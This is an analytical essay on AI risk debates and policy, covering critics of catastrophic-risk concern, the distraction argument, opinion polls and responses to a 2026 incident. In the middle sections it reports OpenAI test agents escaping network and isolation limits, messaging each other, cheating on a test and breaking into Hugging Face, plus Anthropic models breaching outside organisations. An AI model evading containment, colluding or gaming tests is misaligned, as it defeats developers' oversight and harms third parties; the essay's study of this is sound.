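AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals careful, as does regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect any AI system to have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that followed orders in a dangerously literal way would fail early.

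Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk may be zero and research could help to show it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Measurements can't settle in the same way whether leaders will start a nuclear war, and Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI takeover is more like the asteroid. If AI is a normal technology, they rank inequality, mass surveillance and the weakening of democracy well above catastrophic misalignment as risks.

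They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. That includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators defend their computers. They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful models. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies. Making powerful models openly available would have the opposite effects, so a compromise between the two policies may satisfy nobody.

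The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes superintelligence seriously, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that calling a risk speculative does not justify giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection. Astronomers knew the true risk from YR4 might be zero, but they kept observing it until they found out. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they also want policy to reduce uncertainty. But a risk that might be zero justifies research more easily than it justifies permanent restrictions.

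### How Narayanan and Kapoor answered the events of 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They also thought that controlling AI without first aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard".

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No hospital or bank had decided to rely on these agents, so the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expected from customers and their regulators could not have prevented the break-in.

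Their response in September, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, concedes that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent investment in control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

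Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the core of their view. They argue that known safeguards would have prevented the break-in, and that the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. They take this as evidence that dangers will appear gradually. This is a reasonable reading of the incident, but their revised view depends on outside pressure to make developers careful, whereas they originally expected market forces to do much of this. They accept that nobody yet knows whether the public reaction will change how the companies behave.

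Resilience also needs a lot of attention. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, explains why governments had neglected it. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies would have to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting AI companies can take only a decision by the president. The paper's advice would therefore shift politicians' attention without letting them pay less of it overall.

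### The technopanic critique

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that appeals to fear crowd out careful discussion of AI and push politicians toward rules strict enough to stop useful inventions. A "technopanic" is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. The three authors accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics are level-headed.

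They argue that the press makes this worse. In February 2023 a *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and news outlets then competed to be more alarming. By June, *Time* had a cover about "the end of humanity". Some proposals that year were also extreme. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the magazine editor Michael Cuenco called for an indefinite ban on AI.

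Frightened governments have overreached before. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive branch decisions removed the export limits, and encryption now protects online banking.

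Narayanan and Kapoor use the same cases to argue that an intervention needs an unusually strong justification if it responds to harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk gets most of the attention while people play down other risks. The press study by Allaham and colleagues contradicts this, at least by volume, because most coverage up to October 2024 was about other harms. Magazine covers and well-known essays may give a different impression from the thousands of ordinary articles.

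Alarm has not produced many strict rules in the United States either. The next president revoked Biden's executive order, and the alarm of 2026 had not led to a binding federal law by November. The critique may still prove right later. If governments tend to neglect a problem and then act suddenly, as Jones and Baumgartner found, legislators could rush to pass a poor law after a worse incident.

Higgins (2026) renewed the complaint about panic after the Hugging Face incident, though he blames the industry more than the safety campaigners. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* argues that commentators too readily accepted the companies' stories about how powerful their agents are. In his view, OpenAI had simply failed to restrict agents that were following a logical path to an outside server. This explanation makes the incident less mysterious but not much more reassuring, since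 a developer that cannot reliably restrict its agents has a safety problem however capable they are.

### The distraction argument

The argument that fears about future AI distract people from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* of a "blind spot" in research on the effects of AI systems already in use. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the argument more fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in July 2023, soon after the statement on extinction.

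They point out that a government can pass only so many laws in a year and a researcher can study only so many problems. People also copy each other's choice of what to worry about. Making it a global priority to prevent extinction would therefore take time and money from problems such as surveillance, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They argue that this competition is unfair, because someone who treats the harm of extinction as infinite will put it first however unlikely it is. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation.

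They also thought society could safely wait. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. Before AI could do without people, companies would have to automate whole supply chains, and people would have many chances to notice and step in. This argument depends on people noticing and acting in time, and Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they would.

Lazar and colleagues are more concerned with power. They argue that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gain wealth and control, and that the AI executives who signed the statement on extinction are in an ideal position to do the same. Rules against future rogue systems could strengthen these executives' companies. They also argue that the executives should shut down their data centres immediately if AI might soon kill everyone, and that more urgent harms should come first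 if that danger is a long way off. A signatory could reply that the danger is some years away and that preparing for it will take that long.

Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and rapid development then caused the fear. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

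Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising extinction may weaken work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". This does not follow from limited attention alone, because a regulator with one team also has less time for loss of control when it works on hiring algorithms. The claim holds only if reducing present harms also makes extinction less likely. They believe it does, but that needs its own evidence.

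The argument reflects a long quarrel between AI ethics researchers and AI alignment researchers. Ethics researchers tend to ask who gains and who suffers from existing systems, while alignment researchers ask whether anyone could control a far more capable one. Richards and colleagues noticed that leading ethics researchers had signed neither the letter calling for a pause nor the statement on extinction. They found the split odd because both groups want to make AI less harmful, and they criticised some ethics researchers for dismissing AI's progress altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that sceptics of catastrophic risk had become an organised camp only in 2024, largely during the fight over California's AI safety bill.

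Events in 2026 narrowed this split in some places. Narayanan, who wrote the 2023 essay with Lazar and Jeremy Howard, now credits AI safety campaigners with keeping up pressure on the companies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the left-wing magazine The Nation told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. But Higgins's article shows that some critics still see the alarm as a product of the industry's publicity.

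### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

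They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

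The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value corrects for testing many hypotheses at once. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
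| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings of it should have fallen. Only the rating of its impact in the second experiment fell, and that drop just missed statistical significance. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, but it included no Britons, so it could not show whether the drop was specific to Britain. In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well.

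Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi report that bias, misinformation and job losses remained top priorities even for people who had just read about threats to humanity.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. The main measures are also ratings, which capture concern better than salience because a person can rate every harm highly. The experiments took place in 2024, when participants could not have read about a case like Hugging Face.

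### A finite pool of worry

Psychologists had already studied whether people have a "finite pool of worry". The idea goes back to 1991 work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, and Elke Weber later applied it to climate change. If people can worry only so much, a new danger should make them worry less about an old one. Americans' concern about climate change did fall after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment rose.

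COVID-19 provided a stronger test, because a new and frightening danger arrived suddenly. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found in surveys from the United States, Italy and China that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about the climate too.

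Sisco and colleagues found that people's attention, unlike their worry, shifted from climate change to the pandemic. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people tweeted less about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Those tweets also expressed less fear and anger, which does suggest some limit on worry. The research as a whole suggests that people can add a new worry without losing an old one, but that they then talk less about the old one.

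The two kinds of AI harm may compete for attention even less than climate change and COVID-19 did, since readers interested in one may go on to read about the other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes a similar argument. Some campaigners instead lead with everyday harms, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

### Crowding out in legislatures and budgets

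None of these studies shows what happens inside a government, where the distraction argument is most plausible. Ministers have limited time, so attention to extinction can reduce attention to biased algorithms, even though a voter can be very worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as evidence about individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

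Competition for attention between AI risks should be strongest where there is room for only one. The Bletchley summit of 2023 lasted two days and focused on the most advanced models. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Later summits covered a wider range of subjects.

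An agency with a limited staff also has to choose which harms to work on. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it set one group of harms aside by saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the government was turning toward crime and national security at the time, so fear of extinction was probably not the main reason.

Legislatures can address more problems at once, because separate committees can work on separate problems. The European Union's AI Act covers both hiring software and the most capable general models. US states passed far more AI laws in the year after the statement on extinction than in the year before. This suggests that legislatures kept passing laws about existing AI, though it does not show that present harms got their fair share of attention. A proper test would compare how much time the same legislators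 and officials spent on each kind of harm before and after a surge of alarm about extinction.

Bias research and alignment research both compete for money with the making and selling of AI, on which companies spend far more. A foundation that moves a grant from bias research to alignment does take money from bias research, but ending all alignment research would free only a tiny sum compared with what companies spend.

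### Remedies that serve both sides

Many measures would reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. A developer that must let outsiders inspect its models is easier to hold responsible for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities. Lazar and colleagues themselves wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and prepare society for new ones. Gilardi said in a statement from the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be "either-or".

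*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse. For example, a society in which nobody trusts the news would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or agree on limits for dangerous AI. This supports the claim by Richards and colleagues that work on present harms can help prevent extinction. It does not show that such work would be enough, since people could make a hiring algorithm fair and accurate without learning how to control a system that can deceive its testers.

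Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures both sides support, but as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action on any of them. If the two sides had mainly been taking attention from each other, their shared demands should have made more progress. The lack of progress suggests that industry opposition and slow government are bigger obstacles to both sides than their competition for attention.

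Some remedies do conflict, and more attention would not change that. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on the open release of models, which might help prevent a loss of control, could make it harder to keep AI transparent and to stop monopolies. A legislature that cares equally about both kinds of danger still has to decide which to prioritize in such a case.

### What a low probability settles

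Some critics dismiss the risk of extinction from AI because they think it very unlikely. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both, and criticises the editorial for overlooking how risk management works. An engineer does not ignore a failure merely because it is improbable, and the worse the failure would be, the less likely it must be before she can safely ignore it.

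The loss from extinction can be treated as finite, as it is in Jones's expected-loss calculations, so this reasoning does not require accepting Pascal's wager. How much attention a danger deserves also depends on how much that attention can achieve.

Richards and colleagues give asteroids as an example of an existential danger that society is right to spend little on. But with that money, astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA spent roughly $325 million to change the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. People can be relaxed about large asteroids partly because somebody paid to look for them. AI is harder to check because nobody can count the ways it might go wrong. Sceptics who want the public to be equally relaxed about AI therefore have a reason to support research that could justify that attitude.

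## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

People who worry about AI risk have long hoped that a warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe, would push governments to act. One occurred in July 2026, and others followed. These incidents are the best test so far of whether warning shots turn concern into rules. The test is imperfect because they happened in an election year and several laws that might seem like responses to them were already under way.

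### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

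No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to cheating on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers illicitly, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

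The incident was a small case of AI risk in the strict sense, because a developer lost control of its own agents. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's own staff were the first to miss the warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those messages meant, so they fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. This is a problem for the view that experts will notice small failures and correct them before large ones happen, because these experts had the evidence for weeks.

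Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July under a headline about a "security incident", and five weeks later called the same events a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI's account of the events. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the agents' first unauthorised messages in May and most of a later intrusion into OpenAI's research systems, which lasted until 19 July.

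On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its records, or at least to speak publicly. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. These cases make it hard to treat the incident OpenAI disclosed in July as a freak accident at one company.

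### Questions that pollsters asked more than once

A single poll cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late September 58% of voters opposed building superintelligent AI, but nobody knows what the figure would have been in June. Three pollsters repeated their questions. The news agency Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked voters whether they feared for humankind's future. The other two series come from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions in the table are paraphrased.

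| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you fear for humankind's future because of AI? (Reuters/Ipsos) | about 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| Does AI do more harm than good? (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| Do you oppose new data centres in your area? (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |

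The Reuters/Ipsos question comes closest to a real test because it is about AI risk itself and pollsters asked it both before and after the incidents. Fear was no higher in the second poll, though with only two readings, it could have jumped in August and fallen back by October. The wish for a slower pace looks just as steady between Pew's survey in February and AP-NORC's in September.

Gallup's results did change, but they measure a general dislike of AI, and a yearly poll cannot separate the effect of July's events from that of everything else that happened between polls. Opinion in 2026 only returned to its 2023 level, when 40% thought AI did more harm than good. The share who thought so rose most among adults under 30, by 11 points in a year to 47%. In the same age group, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points, so worry about work explains the change at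 least as well as worry about rogue agents.

The Annenberg survey's second round of interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out attacks, so it shows what people thought beforehand. Most respondents took part in both rounds. Opposition to local data centres had risen by almost 12 percentage points in about four months (95% confidence interval 7 to 17 points). Two-thirds of Americans already thought the government was doing too little about AI, and the small rise in the share wanting more regulation was within the margin of error.

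Perhaps most people were already afraid of AI before the incidents. Someone who told Ipsos in 2025 that she feared for humanity could be much more frightened a year later and give the same answer. David Shor's ranking of voters' priorities, in which AI gained more than any other issue over the year, is consistent with that. But the gain also includes concern about jobs and electricity, and some of it may have come before July.

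### Pauses that companies chose

Companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

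These are the clearest effects of the incidents, because the companies acted soon afterwards and gave the incidents as a reason. Delay is also expensive for a business whose rivals keep working. But OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to both the break-in and, "separately", the abilities of its forthcoming model Astra, so it might have tightened some of its controls without the break-in. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again, and no regulator could have extended the August pause.

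In the autumn, employees of AI companies made a more general demand in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

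A company can let evaluators in without losing ground to its rivals, but it would lose ground if it slowed down alone. So companies committed to letting evaluators in, but not to slowing development. Not all of them accepted that the pace was a problem. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

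Employees had a reason to press their employers about AI policy even before they knew about the Hugging Face break-in. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes a "massive" backlash among OpenAI's staff after a political group funded by the company's president, Greg Brockman, helped defeat Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary in June. Bores had written the state's AI safety law. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

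### What governments had already started

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Hosting the event was a change for a president who had resisted almost any limit on AI. But companies signed comparable promises in Seoul in 2024 without a break-in to prompt them, so a voluntary pledge is poor evidence that a warning shot is unusually effective at prompting action.

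A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel would be useful for incidents like those in July, because agents that can break into another company's systems can also break into another country's. The talks set no limits on what either country may build, and the summit also covered trade and military matters.

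Binding rules came mainly from the states, and their timing makes it hard to credit the incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing of the Illinois audit law to 6 July, five days before agents reached Hugging Face's systems. New York had settled the final form of its RAISE Act by April. In Connecticut, a tech trade group asked the governor on 7 May to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

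| 2026 | Event | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| By April | New York settles the text of its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
| 7 May | Trade group asks Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he later signs | Yes |
| 4 June | Bipartisan House proposal would override state AI laws for three years | No |
| 6 July | Illinois's audit law is signed | Yes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
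| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | No |
| 25 September | United States announces AI talks with China | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
| 19 November | One sponsor outlines a stricter FRONTIER Act | No |

The incidents may have helped state AI laws survive. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported the House proposal in June. Arguing for fewer rules was probably harder once developers were admitting to break-ins. But the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, before the incidents.

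### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy. In the NBC exit poll they cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

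The mandate is weaker than it sounds because the question covered both AI and data centres, so the answers may reflect concern about electricity bills more than about the Hugging Face incident. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas opposed having a data centre in their own community. Most Republicans were also opposed, but most of those who were still voted for Republican candidates. Voters in 43 cities approved binding restrictions on data centres, but these concern land, water and power. The Annenberg figures also show that opposition was rising before OpenAI's disclosure.

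The Democrats' victory also has a simpler explanation. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, driven by discontent over prices, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) cites CNN's figures for the share of voters who named each of six issues as their top concern: the economy, democracy, immigration, healthcare, foreign policy and crime. The shares add up to 100%, so AI was either missing from the list or chosen by almost nobody. Either way, the figures cannot support a claim that AI decided the result.

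Campaign money backed both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Public First, a political group that Amodei and other AI safety advocates fund (not the polling firm of the same name), spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Its win rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it supported want regulation anyway. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest recipients of its support, favours "federal guardrails".

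The election did bring people who know the subject into Congress. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of major AI laws in California and Colorado, will sit in the House. Politicians may also have drawn a lesson from the results, whether or not AI caused them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's spending.

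### One bill, before and after

Lawmakers became more willing to discuss regulation in the autumn. In mid-September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that they were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition. On 4 December, AP still found no clear agreement on what a final law should contain. By then, the proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their own systems.

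Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they must have drafted most of it earlier. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, it would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

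The incidents probably explain some of this revision. Wider incident reporting addresses a problem seen in July, when the public learned about OpenAI's agents only because two companies chose to disclose what had happened. The election explains the treatment of state laws better than the incidents do. With a Democratic majority coming, Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner in the House and could drop a concession to the industry. In the Senate, her party will still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican members of the House.

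Other AI measures were moving faster. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres. A scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China prompted the leaders of both parties in the House to support adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Organised interests had been pressing for action on electricity prices and Chinese chip purchases since long before July. Neither measure would have restrained the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

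People were still paying attention to the incidents in December, five months after the break-in, but some of that attention had moved to Nvidia. AP began its survey of AI legislation with the growing abilities of AI models and their unauthorised cyberattacks, but put Nvidia first in the headline. It wrote that the sense of urgency had grown that week after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at two congressional hearings. A newer scandal can keep a subject in the news while changing what people want done about it. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began in the House in November with more than two dozen members, may outlast the news coverage. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to work out the cause quickly and advise Congress, though it has no power over developers.

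### An accident that did produce a law

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

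A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The disaster got it passed, and in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, President Franklin Roosevelt signed it as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In response to the disaster, legislators had also added a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug was safe before they sold it.

The FRONTIER Act has been through only the second of these. Part of the difference is that parents who had lost a child wrote to the president in 1937, while a break-in that leaked some data left no bereaved parents to write. The drug industry also had no foreign rival that politicians feared more than bad medicine, and Roosevelt was willing to sign the bill.

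The remedy for drugs was also simpler, because a drug harms hardly anyone before it goes on sale, so a government can check it at that point. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, using a model the company never meant to release, so a rule about releases would have come too late. To prevent the break-in, a law would have had to govern how developers run experiments on their own premises. Officials have much less experience regulating such experiments, and companies guard them more closely.

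On the 1938 timetable, Congress would have until March 2027, eight months after OpenAI's disclosure, so it is not yet late. The members elected in November do not take their seats until January.

### Rival explanations

By December 2026 companies had changed their behaviour more than voters had changed their opinions, and federal law had not changed. Governments talked and drafted more, which required little of them. This pattern fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of friction, since an executive can pause a training run in an afternoon without a legislature's approval.

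It also fits a less flattering explanation, that developers moved quickly to avoid legislation. A company can cite independent evaluators and a signed accord as evidence that it has dealt with the problem. AP notes that it is unclear how much government oversight the companies would accept. Their conduct so far does not reveal their motives, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both have paused in August. Once a binding bill came close to passing, only a sincere company would support audits that it could not cancel.

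Congress may have been responding to the election, electricity prices and Nvidia rather than to the incidents. The laws it passes in 2027 could help show which mattered. Compulsory incident reporting or rules for internal testing would be partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, because they would address what went wrong there. The proposed limits on chip exports and data centres had other causes, and passing both might not make another incident like July's less likely.

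## Improving norms step by step from the ones that hold now

The incremental approach starts from current norms and tightens them as support grows. It depends on getting companies to routinely test their models and publish the results. Its supporters think a strict demand protects nobody if every developer rejects it, and that legislators can more easily write a modest one into law once several developers have shown it is workable by adopting it.

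Their main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky helped METR, the research group that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, develop the idea. He then led work on the version Anthropic adopted in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He worries that a burdensome safeguard with a small benefit takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety, encourages other staff to follow its wording and ignore its purpose, and turns people against safety work in general.

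He hoped that company policies would push developers to work urgently on safeguards, because it is embarrassing to fall short of a public standard. He also hoped the policies would let companies try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree on which AI abilities are dangerous. These voluntary practices would be the minimum for regulation if political will turned out to be strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it turned out to be weak.

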